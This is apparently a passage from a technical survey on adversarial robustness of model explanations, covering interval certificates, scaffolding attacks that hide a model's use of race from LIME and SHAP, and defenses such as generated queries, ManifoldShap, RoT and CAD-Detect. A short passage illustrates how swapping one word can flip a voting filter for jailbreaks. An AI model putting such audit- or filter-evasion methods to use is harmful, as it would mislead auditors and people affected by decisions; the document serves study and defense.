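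Interval bounds apply to gradient explanations and can cover changes to the input as well as the network's weights. Wicker and colleagues (2023) replace each input value, or each weight, with a range and carry the ranges forward through the network and back through the gradient calculation. This gives a range for every score in the explanation.

In the two-feature network, suppose each feature can change by up to 0.01. At (0.9, 0.1), the first feature always remains larger, so the gradient provably stays (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.49), either feature could be larger, so each score can only be bounded between 0 and 1, which guarantees nothing. In deep networks, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so useful bounds generally require training the network to keep the ranges narrow.

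A certificate over weights protects against an attacker who slightly adjusts a trained network to change its saliency maps, but not against an owner who builds a different model from scratch.

### Does the prediction survive when more features are revealed?

Some guarantees with "stability" in their name don't limit how much an attribution changes. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a set of selected features, such as the top-scoring quarter, and hide the rest of the input from the model. They call the explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when a few more features become visible. In one example, a vision transformer recognized a loggerhead sea turtle from only the patches of a photograph that LIME selected, but its prediction changed to "coral reef" when three more patches were revealed.

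Xue and colleagues introduced a certificate for this property in 2023, called multiplicative smoothing. It replaces the model with an average over many copies of the input, each of which keeps every feature with probability $\lambda$ and hides it otherwise. A newly revealed feature can affect only the copies that keep it, so it changes the average probability of any class by at most $\lambda$. Revealing $r$ features can therefore lower the leading class by $r\lambda$ and raise the runner-up by $r\lambda$. The gap between the two classes is at most 1, so the guarantee can't extend beyond

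$$r = \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the smoothed model receives a quarter of the selected features at a time, and the certificate covers at most two additional patches out of 196. A smaller $\lambda$ covers more patches but makes the model less accurate.

Jin and colleagues avoid this trade-off by measuring a weaker property. Their "soft stability" is the share of random additions, of up to $r$ features, that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by testing random additions on the original model, without smoothing. About 150 tests estimate the share to within 10 percentage points at 90% confidence, however many features the input has. The method takes far less computation than the smoothing certificates, and it gives informative results even when $r$ is large.

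They also use sampling to certify "hard" stability, where no addition may change the prediction. If 459 random additions all leave it unchanged, then with 99% confidence fewer than 1% of additions would change it. With 49 of 196 patches selected, there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more, so nearly 5,300 of these could still change the prediction, and an attacker who can choose the patches needs only one.

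On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable in this sense than gradient-based ones, and all of them were more stable than a random selection of patches. On RoBERTa, a language model that classified tweets, there was no clear difference in stability between the explainers. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often made explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy.

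None of this protects against input manipulation. An attacker could alter a photograph so that LIME selects entirely different patches, and the new selection might be just as stable as the old one.

### Does the explanation reveal what the attacker changed?

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) considers an attacker who changes the prediction while trying to keep the explanation looking normal, as in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. It guarantees that if the attacker alters only a few features, those features appear among the most important ones.

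The proof applies to models that classify many random subsets of the input's features and choose the class with the most votes. Developers use such voting to defend classifiers against manipulated inputs and to protect language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety rules. A feature's score is the share of the subsets containing it that the model assigned to the winning class, divided by the number of features in the input. The scores add up to the winning class's share of the vote.

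For example, a filter might judge a ten-word message by majority vote among all 45 pairs of its words. At first, 25 pairs vote "harmful" and 20 vote "harmless". An attacker then replaces one word, which affects only the nine pairs that contain it. If five of those nine had voted "harmful" and all nine now vote "harmless", the verdict flips to "harmless" by 25 votes to 20. The new word scores 0.10, because every pair that contains it voted for the winning class, while the other words average 0.05. Since only pairs with the altered word can change their votes, an attacker can hardly change the outcome without raising that word's score.

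The scores reuse votes that the model has collected, so they add only about 0.03 seconds. Running LIME or KernelSHAP on a voting model repeats the entire vote for every synthetic query, which can take more than a million calls to the underlying model.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a model that reads its whole input at once, because a changed word could affect the verdict through its interaction with every other word. Even for a voting model, the guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words, since fewer subsets remain unchanged.

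## Does querying with realistic inputs protect LIME and SHAP?

Certificates can't help an auditor when the model's owner is the attacker. But a scaffolded model deceives the auditor only as well as its detector distinguishes real records from an explainer's queries. Several defenses therefore keep LIME and SHAP but send queries that look like real records.

### What the owner gives up when the detector fails

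Take a scaffolded model that outputs the value of race, $r$, for inputs that pass the detector and the value of a decoy, $u$, for inputs that the detector flags. Both values are 0 or 1. Suppose the detector flags a share $q$ of the explainer's queries and a share $p$ of real people's records, and that its flags don't depend on $r$ or $u$. The model's average output for a query is then

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid r, u] = (1 - q)\,r + q\,u$$

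LIME's regression recovers these coefficients, so it gives race a score of $1 - q$ and the decoy a score of $q$. The decoy ranks first only if $q$ is above ½.

LIME's ordinary noise produces records so odd that a detector can flag nearly all of them ($q$ close to 1) and almost no real records ($p$ close to 0). The owner can then apply the discriminatory rule to almost everyone while the explanation points to the decoy. If the queries come from the same distribution as the real records, no detector can flag one group more often than the other, so $q = p$. To make the explanation rank the decoy above race, the owner would have to apply the decoy to more than half of the real people, which would make it the model's main factor and the explanation correct.

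No generator matches the real distribution exactly, so the model's owner usually keeps some advantage in telling the queries from real inputs. The size of that advantage depends on the generator, the data set and what the owner knows about the queries.

### Replacing LIME's noise with generated records

In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) take their queries from CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables. In such a network, a generator invents records and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and training improves both together. The approach suits this problem because the owner's detector likewise tries to tell the auditor's queries from real records.

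CTGAN-LIME, the resulting method, has three steps:

1. It gives the generator the categorical values of the record to be explained, so that the invented records resemble it.
2. In one version, it discards every invented record that the discriminator scores below a threshold.
3. It fits LIME's linear model to the scaffolded model's answers on the remaining records.

The categorical values can only influence the generator's output, not fix it. If every query had the defendant's own race, the regression could not measure the effect of race. The sample COMPAS records that Saito and colleagues print include both race values.

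The tests used two attackers. One trained the detector on LIME's ordinary noise, as Slack and colleagues had done. The other had access to the CTGAN generator and trained the detector on its output.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, tried three other generators and applied them to SHAP as well:

- A tree generator builds a forest of random trees. It sets some feature values on the way down a tree and draws the rest from the real records in the leaf where it ends up.
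- An RBF generator describes the data as a collection of bell-shaped clusters and draws records from them.
- An autoencoder compresses a record into a short code and rebuilds it many times with random parts of the network switched off, which yields slightly different copies.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja paired every explainer's generator with every attacker's generator. The table gives the percentage of held-out records on which the sensitive feature ranked first in their tests with one decoy. The number before each slash is for an attacker who trained the detector on the explainer's ordinary queries, and the number after it is for one who trained the detector with the same generator as the explainer.

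| Explainer and generator | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, CTGAN | 99.7 / 82.7 | 61.2 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 0.6 |
| LIME, CTGAN with filter | 99.9 / 84.3 | 60.8 / 28.8 | 7.0 / 6.2 |
| LIME, trees | 100 / 100 | 100 / 92 | 0 / 0 |
| LIME, RBF | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LIME, autoencoder | 67.6 / 49.2 | 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 26.0 |
| SHAP, trees | 92.9 / 20.2 | 28.0 / 0 | 23.5 / 0 |
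| SHAP, RBF | 84.1 / 10.4 | 17.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SHAP, autoencoder | 44.7 / 20.7 | 18.8 / 25.0 | 11.5 / 15.5 |

LIME with its ordinary queries did not rank the sensitive feature first on any record in either study. Ordinary SHAP ranked it first on 42.6%, 9.9% and 18.0% of records in the study by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja.

Generated queries protect LIME on COMPAS, and the tree generator does so even when the attacker uses the same generator. The RBF generator scored 100% on COMPAS and German Credit against the original attack but 0% on both once the attacker used it too, so testing against an unprepared attacker can be very misleading.

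The tree result on COMPAS fits the formula above. When the attacker trained the detector with the tree generator, the model applied the discriminatory rule to only 54% of the real held-out defendants, compared with 98% when the attacker trained it on LIME's noise. If the detector flagged queries at about the same rate as real records, race would score about 0.54 and the decoy about 0.46, so race would always rank first. The defense exposed the model's use of race and also cut the share of real defendants subject to the discriminatory rule by nearly half.

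Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also considered a cautious model owner who applies the discriminatory rule only when the detector is confident that a record is real. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 70% cut the share of defendants who faced the rule from 54% to 14%. Race then ranked first in the explanations less often, but it also affected fewer decisions.

### Why Communities and Crime is harder

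No generator reliably put the sensitive feature first on the Communities and Crime data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute this to dependencies between the features. The data set lists the shares of each community's population in different groups, and those shares have to add up to 1. A generator is unlikely to follow such rules exactly, and a detector can easily learn to spot violations.

The amount of data probably matters too. Setting aside a tenth of the records for testing left about 5,550 COMPAS records with seven features each, but only about 1,800 communities with 100 features each.

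Requiring the sensitive feature to rank first is also a strict test when there are 100 features, many of them closely related. The filtered version of CTGAN-LIME put it in the top ten in 84.0% of explanations. Ordinary LIME did so in 9.2%, about what a random ranking would give. An auditor who read the top ten features from the filtered version would usually see the sensitive one.

When the attacker had the generator, the filtered version still scored 83.2%, but the unfiltered version fell from 31.3% to 10.8%. Most of the protection therefore came from the discriminator's filter. Saito and colleagues don't say whether the attacker's training records also passed through the filter. If they didn't, an attacker who copied the filter might do better.

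Saito and colleagues state that CTGAN-LIME remained more accurate than LIME even against the attacker who had the generator. That holds for the filtered version but not always for the unfiltered one. On German Credit, gender was among the top five features in 56.8% of unfiltered CTGAN-LIME explanations and 64.8% of ordinary LIME explanations. A random ranking of the nine features would put gender in the top five 56% of the time.

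### SHAP's problem with mixed records

SHAP gained less than LIME, probably because it mixes each generated record with the real one. LIME sends a generated record to the model whole, but SHAP uses it only to fill in some features of the real record, and combining two realistic records can produce an unrealistic one.

The simplest improvement is to take the filler values from similar records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja could also use the tree generator to create filler records around the record being explained. For Communities and Crime, this raised the rate for SHAP from 23.5% to 64.5% against the original attack. That was the best result for the data set against an attacker who trained on SHAP's ordinary queries. Against an attacker with the tree generator, the rate fell to 2.5%.

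Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) follow the same idea in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, compares a record with a local reference population instead of the whole data set. They found that using a more local population puts more of the queries on the data manifold, the region where real data lie, and that this makes the attributions more robust to attack.

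Ordinary SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average for everyone, while Neighbourhood SHAP explains why it differs from the average for similar cases. If the neighborhood of a Black defendant contains only Black defendants, filling in race from a neighbor never changes it, so race gets a score of zero even if the model explicitly discriminates by race. An auditor has to choose a neighborhood that is narrow enough to keep the mixed inputs realistic but wide enough to include people of other races.

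Blesch and colleagues proposed using knockoffs as fillers in 2023. A knockoff is a synthetic counterpart of a record, constructed so that swapping any set of features between the records and their knockoffs leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If the knockoffs are exact, every mixture of real and knockoff values that SHAP sends to the model is as typical as a real record, as the defense requires. Constructing knockoffs requires a good model of how all the features vary together, which is also the difficulty with generators.

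Even with its ordinary queries, IME, an older explainer that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling instead of regression, ranked the sensitive feature first for 77% of COMPAS records and 67% of German Credit records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend it for sensitive situations, but it ranked the feature first for only 7.5% of Communities and Crime records. The tree generator didn't make IME more robust, but it cut the number of samples needed by roughly 30% to 50%.

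### An unused feature can get credit

Realistic queries have a drawback even when nobody is manipulating the model. Suppose $x_1$ is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. What should an explanation of the prediction at (1, 1) look like?

A Shapley value depends on $v(S)$, the average output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. There are two common ways to define it. Interventional Shapley values hold the known features at their actual values and draw the others independently of them:

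$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. On-manifold Shapley values draw the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In the example, the definitions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional version still draws $x_1$ by coin flip, so the average output is 0.5. The on-manifold version conditions on $x_2 = 1$, which implies $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 1.

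| Definition | $v$, nothing known | $v$, only $x_1$ known | $v$, only $x_2$ known | $v$, both known | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| On-manifold | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each feature's credit is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known. Under the on-manifold definition, whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.25, even though the model never uses $x_2$.

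LIME has the same problem with realistic queries. If every query is (0, 0) or (1, 1), any pair of coefficients that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, and LIME's usual penalty on large coefficients leads to ½ and ½. This may partly explain why generated queries changed LIME's explanations of honest models so much. On COMPAS, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured average changes of 0.02 to 0.20 per score for LIME, depending on the model and generator, and 0.01 to 0.05 for SHAP. Saito and colleagues found that their queries did not make explanations noticeably less precise, but their measure checks whether similar records get the same prediction, not whether the right feature gets the credit.

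Knockoffs give yet another result, with both features getting zero attribution. The only valid knockoff of a perfect copy is the copy itself, so filling in values from it never changes the record.

### Which answer is right?

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, summarize the dispute. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that $v(S)$ should capture the effect of setting the known features to their values. Observing $x_2 = 1$ tells us something about $x_1$, but setting $x_2$ to 1 doesn't change $x_1$. They distinguish real-world quantities from the numbers entered into the model. A defendant's age may influence the number of prior convictions, but typing a different age into the form leaves the other inputs unchanged. On this view, 0.5 and 0 are the right attributions, and on-manifold values can credit a feature the model doesn't use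 because it correlates with one the model does use.

Frye and colleagues objected in 2021 to explanations that depend on how a model behaves far from real data, where nobody trained or tested it and its behavior may never affect anyone. The coin example also supports this objection. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ give identical outputs on every input that can occur, but their interventional attributions are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). The attributions differ only because of inputs that never occur. All three models get the same on-manifold attribution.

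This difference matters for scaffolding. Suppose an owner wants to use $x_1$ but have explanations show $x_2$ instead. The scaffolded model outputs $x_1$ when the two features match and $x_2$ when they don't. Since $x_1 = x_2$ when they match, the model outputs $x_2$ for every input. It is the same function as a model that uses only $x_2$, so no explainer that only queries the model could tell them apart. The interventional attribution (0, 0.5) describes that function correctly.

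The choice between the two definitions should depend on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to know which inputs the code depends on needs the interventional version. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats real people has good reason to ignore its outputs on impossible inputs, because a dishonest owner can set those outputs to anything. The auditor must then accept that an on-manifold explanation spreads credit to correlated features. If a lender's model uses only the applicant's neighborhood, and neighborhood tracks race closely, an on-manifold explanation will give race a large score. That score may alert the auditor to indirect discrimination, but it doesn't show that the model uses race.

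Decoys correlated with race also weaken the on-manifold approach. Slack and colleagues used decoys unrelated to race. When Taufiq and colleagues used correlated decoys, on-manifold explanations of the scaffolded models ranked a decoy first more often than race on both COMPAS and Communities and Crime.

### ManifoldShap as a compromise

ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, starts from interventional queries and drops those that fall outside a chosen region $Z$ of plausible inputs:

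$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big]$$

For this it needs only a classifier that recognizes members of $Z$, which is often easier to train than a model of every feature given every combination of the others. (For gradient-based explainers, a related defense projects the gradient onto the data manifold.)

ManifoldShap's robustness guarantee follows the same reasoning as Lin, Covert and Lee's bound for changes to the model, except that only differences inside $Z$ matter, because ManifoldShap ignores the model's outputs elsewhere. A scaffolded model that applies its discriminatory rule everywhere in $Z$ therefore gets the same explanation as a model that applies that rule to every input.

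When features are correlated, ManifoldShap's answer can depend on where the user sets the threshold for a plausible input. Suppose $x_2$ copies the coin only 90% of the time, so the combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each occur in 5% of cases. If $Z$ includes them, ManifoldShap gives the interventional answer of 0.5 and 0, while on-manifold Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.2. If $Z$ excludes them as too rare, ManifoldShap gives 0.25 and 0.25, as it does for a perfect copy. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero credit if $Z$ allows every combination of the individual features' plausible values, but this condition usually fails when features are correlated.

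Their simulation suggests that the compromise often works. They drew 500 points with two features that had a correlation of 0.85, and the true model used only the first. The second feature ranked first for 4% of the points with ManifoldShap, for more than 30% with on-manifold Shapley values and for none with interventional values. They then changed the model only outside $Z$, so that it depended strongly on the second feature there. That feature then ranked first for more than half of the points with interventional values and for about 10% with ManifoldShap.

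The same paper shows that another way of discounting unlikely inputs can fail. Random joint baseline Shapley, a method from 2022, multiplies the model's output by the input's probability density. Suppose both features are independent standard normal variables and $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so the product depends only on $x_2$. The method therefore assigns zero attribution to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

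On COMPAS and Communities and Crime, Taufiq and colleagues repeated the scaffolding attack and explained 500 held-out records from each data set. With ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most records, and no decoy ranked first for any. This test favored the defense because ManifoldShap kept only queries in $Z$, the same region where the model applied the discriminatory rule. A real auditor would have to estimate $Z$ without seeing the owner's detector. If the auditor's region extended beyond the owner's, the model would answer some queries with its harmless rule. A smaller region reduces this risk but gives more credit to features the model doesn't use.

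### Explaining without synthetic queries

*Rule of Thumb*, the August 2026 paper that reuses the setup of Slack and colleagues, avoids the detector by sending no synthetic queries at all. Its method, RoT, collects the model's outputs on real records and fits one additive model to all of them:

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big)$$

$C(x)$ is the output of the audited model, $f_j(x_j)$ is the score of feature $j$, and $G$ is a constant. $F$ is a fixed curve that turns the sum into a probability for yes-or-no decisions. During fitting, RoT hides features at random, so the formula has to give a reasonable estimate for any subset $J$ of known features.

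The tests covered models built to fool LIME and models built to fool SHAP. Both kinds were tested with one decoy and, on two of the data sets, also with two decoys. The table gives the percentage of records on which the sensitive feature ranked first.

| Data set and number of decoys | LIME | RoT, model built against LIME | SHAP | RoT, model built against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
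| COMPAS, two | 0.3 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 100.0 |
| German Credit, one | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0.0 | 89.5 | 4.0 | 90.5 |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0.0 | 91.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 |

RoT's result of about 90% on Communities and Crime stands out because the generators mostly failed there. However, the RoT paper compared it only with ordinary LIME and SHAP, and comparisons across studies are unreliable. Under the same attack on COMPAS with one decoy, race kept first place in ordinary SHAP's ranking for 16% of records in Slack and colleagues' study, 43% in Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's and 2% in the RoT paper. These differences are as large as many of the gains reported for the defenses.

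The objection to on-manifold Shapley values also applies to RoT, because it measures how well a feature predicts the model's output. In the coin example, with a squared-error loss and each feature hidden half the time, RoT gives $x_1$ and its unused copy a score of ⅓ each. Because $f_j$ depends only on the value of feature $j$, any two people of the same race also get the same score for race, even if the model penalizes race only for young defendants.

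### What data does the auditor need?

All the generators need a sample of real records from the population that the model serves. In the tests by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, the auditor and the attacker trained on the same records, which favors the auditor because in practice the owner usually has far more data. A generator fitted to a small sample, or to records from another state, will produce queries that differ from the owner's real records, and the detector can exploit the difference. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore want the law to give inspecting authorities access to the training data of sensitive models.

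They add that even a few explanations that the deception fails to change would be enough to raise suspicion. This is reasonable for rules as crude as those in these experiments. The argument is weaker for a model with a moderate bias, because explanations of a model with no hidden bias will also sometimes rank a sensitive feature first, especially if realistic queries spread credit among correlated features.

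An auditor with few records can use simpler methods, such as discarding implausible queries with an anomaly detector. Even without any records, an auditor can exclude impossible queries with CLIME, a variant of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues that lets the user set logical constraints every query must satisfy. For court records, one constraint might be that nobody has spent more years in prison than they have lived. Constraints like this make the queries harder to detect, but a query can satisfy all of them and still be unlike any real defendant's record.

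According to *Rule of Thumb*, Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, but it doesn't normally let them send a system new inputs. So they may be able to generate realistic inputs but not query the system with them. A journalist or researcher with access to a public web form can send queries but lacks the data to make them realistic. RoT needs only recorded inputs and outputs, so it suits the regulator better. But if these come from the owner's data sets, the owner knows in advance which records an inspector will check.

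## Can an auditor detect a model that games its explainer?

Realistic queries make an audit hard to distinguish from ordinary use. An auditor can also send the explainer's usual unrealistic queries and check whether the model applies a different rule to them than to data from real people. Carmichael and Scheirer built two tools on this idea. CAD-Detect estimates whether a model is scaffolded, and CAD-Defend tries to repair the explanation.

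Conditional anomaly detection (CAD) looks for outputs that are unusual given the input. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, so it would flag most of LIME's queries whether or not the model is gaming the explainer.

### Scoring an answer by its neighbors

The auditor collects real records, which need not be the ones the owner trained on, and asks the model for its decision on each. To score the decision on a new query, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real records and splits them into those that got the same decision as the query and those that got the other one. If the two groups lie at distances $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$, the score is

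$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

If same-label neighbors lie at distance 4 and other-label neighbors at distance 1, the score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which is suspicious. Swapping the distances gives 0.8. The score is 1 if all 15 neighbors got the same decision as the query and 0 if none did.

Carmichael and Scheirer set each group's distance to that of its farthest member, and found that other choices separated scaffolded from unscaffolded models about equally well. The score depends on distances, not on how many neighbors agree with the query. For example, if 14 neighbors agree and the farthest of them is at distance 2, while the only one that disagrees is at distance 1, the score is only 0.33.

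On COMPAS, the scaffolded model answers flagged queries using a random decoy instead of race. It therefore rates a synthetic variant of a Black defendant as low risk when the decoy is 0, although it rates similar real defendants as high risk. Because the decoy is unrelated to race, about half the flagged queries should get a different rating from their neighbors.

### Comparing real records with the explainer's queries

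CAD-Detect turns these scores into a verdict on the whole model:

1. It sets aside a tenth of the real records and uses the rest as the reference set for finding neighbors.
2. It scores the model's decisions on the records it set aside.
3. It generates the explainer's synthetic queries around the same records and scores the model's decisions on those.
4. It subtracts the area under the cumulative distribution of the real scores from the area under that of the synthetic scores, and reports an attack if the difference exceeds a threshold.

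For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the cumulative distribution is one minus the average score. The statistic in step 4 is therefore effectively the average score of the real records minus that of the synthetic queries.

The tests used COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, with scaffolding like that of Slack and colleagues. On German Credit, the harmless rule used a real feature, loan payments as a share of income, instead of an invented decoy. The table gives the average difference over ten trials, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 across trials.

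| Data set | Model | Difference with LIME | Difference with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | not scaffolded | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| COMPAS | scaffolded, one decoy | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| COMPAS | scaffolded, two decoys | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | not scaffolded | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| German Credit | scaffolded | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | not scaffolded | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Communities and Crime | scaffolded, one decoy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
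| Communities and Crime | scaffolded, two decoys | 0.12 | 0.12 |

CAD-Detect caught every attack without a false positive for any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 with SHAP, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 with LIME. The LIME range is too narrow to rely on, because the weakest attack scored 0.12 and the highest-scoring unscaffolded model scored 0.11, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a rerun could easily reverse their order. Carmichael and Scheirer also found these ranges by looking at the results, whereas a real auditor has to choose a threshold before seeing the model.

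Unscaffolded models probably score above zero under LIME because its queries land so far from real data that all real records are about equally distant. If a query is at distance 20 from the same-label group and 21 from the other group, the query scores 0.51, and if the model gives the opposite answer, it scores 0.49. Such scores are weak evidence of the model's rule, and they lower the synthetic average even when the model is unscaffolded.

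An auditor could compare a suspect model with an honest one for the same data set instead of using one threshold for every data set. The gap would be wide on COMPAS (0.11 against 0.30) but narrow on Communities and Crime (0.09 against 0.12).

The statistic produced no false positives, but it was tried on only three unscaffolded models, which were apparently one-feature rules like the ones inside the scaffolds. A complicated model without a scaffold may also behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and its answers there would conflict with those on neighboring inputs. I'd want to see the false-positive rate on ordinary trained models before anyone used this statistic to accuse a model's owner.

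The method needs little data. On COMPAS, scoring was almost as good with 10% of the records, and the statistic became consistent at about 1,000 synthetic queries. Explaining the whole test set with LIME or SHAP takes millions of queries.

### Filtering out the suspicious answers

CAD-Defend applies the same score to one explanation at a time. It generates the explainer's queries, discards those that score below a threshold (0.75 in the experiments), and generates more until it has enough. The explainer then fits its linear model to the remaining queries.

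Carmichael and Scheirer measured how closely each explanation's feature ranking matched the features the model used. For LIME on COMPAS, the score was 0.31 without scaffolding. Scaffolding with one decoy lowered it to 0.23, and CAD-Defend raised it back to 0.30. Scaffolding with two decoys lowered it to 0.10, and CAD-Defend raised it back to 0.31. On German Credit, scaffolding lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.18, and CAD-Defend restored it fully.

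They also report that the defended explanations differ little from those of an unscaffolded model, with an average squared difference per score between 0.00 and 0.05. Because this measure averages over all the features, it barely reflects large changes to a few scores when a dataset has many features. In Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, moving a score of 1 from race to a decoy would produce a difference of only 0.02.

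The filter has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose it works perfectly and keeps a flagged query only if the answer matches the neighbors' decisions. Those decisions follow race and the answer follows the decoy, so race and the decoy have the same value in every surviving query. LIME then splits the credit evenly between them, as with the coin and its copy.

With two decoys, the harmless rule predicts high risk when exactly one of them is 1. Neither decoy predicts the answer alone, so race should get all the credit. Consistent with this, for LIME on COMPAS, the difference from the unscaffolded explanation was 0.05 with one decoy and 0.00 with two. On Communities and Crime, CAD-Defend with one decoy moved the sensitive feature into second place more often but not into first, while with two decoys it worked. A tie between race and an invented feature would still alert an auditor,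 but part of CAD-Defend's success probably comes from the particular harmless rules in the test.

### Limits that Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge

Realistic records can be expensive or hard to collect, and the owner may charge for queries. The auditor should also spread the queries out, since a sudden burst would arouse suspicion. The owner might also recognize the audit if many consecutive queries are similar. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people, which is feasible because the method needs only a small share of them.

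The tests did not include an owner who uses the attack irregularly. If the model applies its harmless rule to only some of the explainer's queries, fewer answers conflict with their neighbors, and the score difference between scaffolded and unscaffolded models shrinks. On Communities and Crime with LIME, where scaffolded models already scored only 0.03 above the unscaffolded one, the two would soon be impossible to tell apart.

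### When the provider writes the explanation

CAD-Detect assumes that the auditor runs the explainer. But a customer refused a loan usually gets an explanation computed by the lender, who can alter the scores directly. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, studied how well others can detect such changes. They trained text classifiers on movie reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers, and explained them with Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal signals with their gradients to score each word. They then altered the scores, either by setting those of selected words to zero or by multiplying every score by a random factor between $1 - k$ and $1 + k$.

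The supervised detector was a network that took the text, the explanation and the decision as input and was trained on examples labeled truthful or deceptive. It was right more than 90% of the time when the alterations were strong. When they were slight, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a detector needs many examples labeled deceptive, which real auditors seldom have.

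The other approach needs no labels. Schneider and colleagues trained 35 stand-in networks to imitate the provider's reported decisions and explained each with Grad-CAM. One check tested whether the provider's scores were unusually far from the stand-ins' average. Another tested whether a classifier could reproduce the decisions as accurately from the provider's explanations as from the stand-ins'. The first check reliably detected even small omissions and did much better on them than the second. When scores were randomly distorted, detection was reliable for every deceptive model only at $k = 0.8$, where each score could change by up to 80%.

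The arithmetic explains why small lies get through. Let $a$ be a word's true score and $m$ the stand-ins' average. Random distortion raises the expected squared gap between the reported score and the average from $(a - m)^2$ to

$$(a - m)^2 + \frac{a^2 k^2}{3}$$

The added term is as large as an honest disagreement of 46% of the score at $k = 0.8$, and of 12% at $k = 0.2$. Networks trained separately on the same decisions may well differ by more than 12%. Knowing the provider's architecture helps, because the stand-ins then resemble the real model and disagree less with each other.

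People were much worse at this than the networks. Schneider and colleagues asked participants to rate on a five-point scale whether a review's classification was correct. The 140 participants whose answers they kept rated true classifications 3.74 on average and false ones with a matching explanation 3.58.

An auditor cannot detect some lies from a provider's outputs alone. For example, if a provider always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match, its outputs are identical to those of an honest model trained on swapped labels. An auditor would need independent knowledge of cats and dogs to notice the swap.

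### Why one false explanation can't be recognized

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove a similar limit on detecting discrimination. They compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives another reason, such as "you're wearing white shoes." The customer can check that the reason is true of them and fits the decision, but not that the bouncer applies it to everyone.

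A dishonest service can do the same for every customer. It decides with its discriminatory model, then explains the decision with a harmless model that gives the same decision for that customer. Such a model always exists. Reversing any harmless yes-or-no rule that disagrees with the decision produces one that agrees, so exactly half of all possible harmless rules would work. A single explanation therefore gives no evidence of whether the service discriminates.

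Two answers can contradict each other, though. If the bouncer refuses one person for wearing white shoes and admits another in white shoes, the shoes weren't the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but different sensitive features, and get different decisions. Every discriminatory model has at least one such pair, because otherwise changing the sensitive features would never change a decision, and the model would not be using them. Schneider and colleagues prove a closely related result for explanations that leave out a feature.

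Whether a pair is incoherent depends only on the decisions. The explanations matter because they contain the claim that the pair disproves. Anti-discrimination groups have long used the same test, sending matched applicants to the same landlord or club.

An auditor will have difficulty finding a pair of profiles that differ only in sensitive features but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, treating employment, sex/marital status, age, and foreign nationality as sensitive. They took 50 clients and replaced each one's sensitive features with those of each of the other 49 in turn. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four features, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex/marital status.

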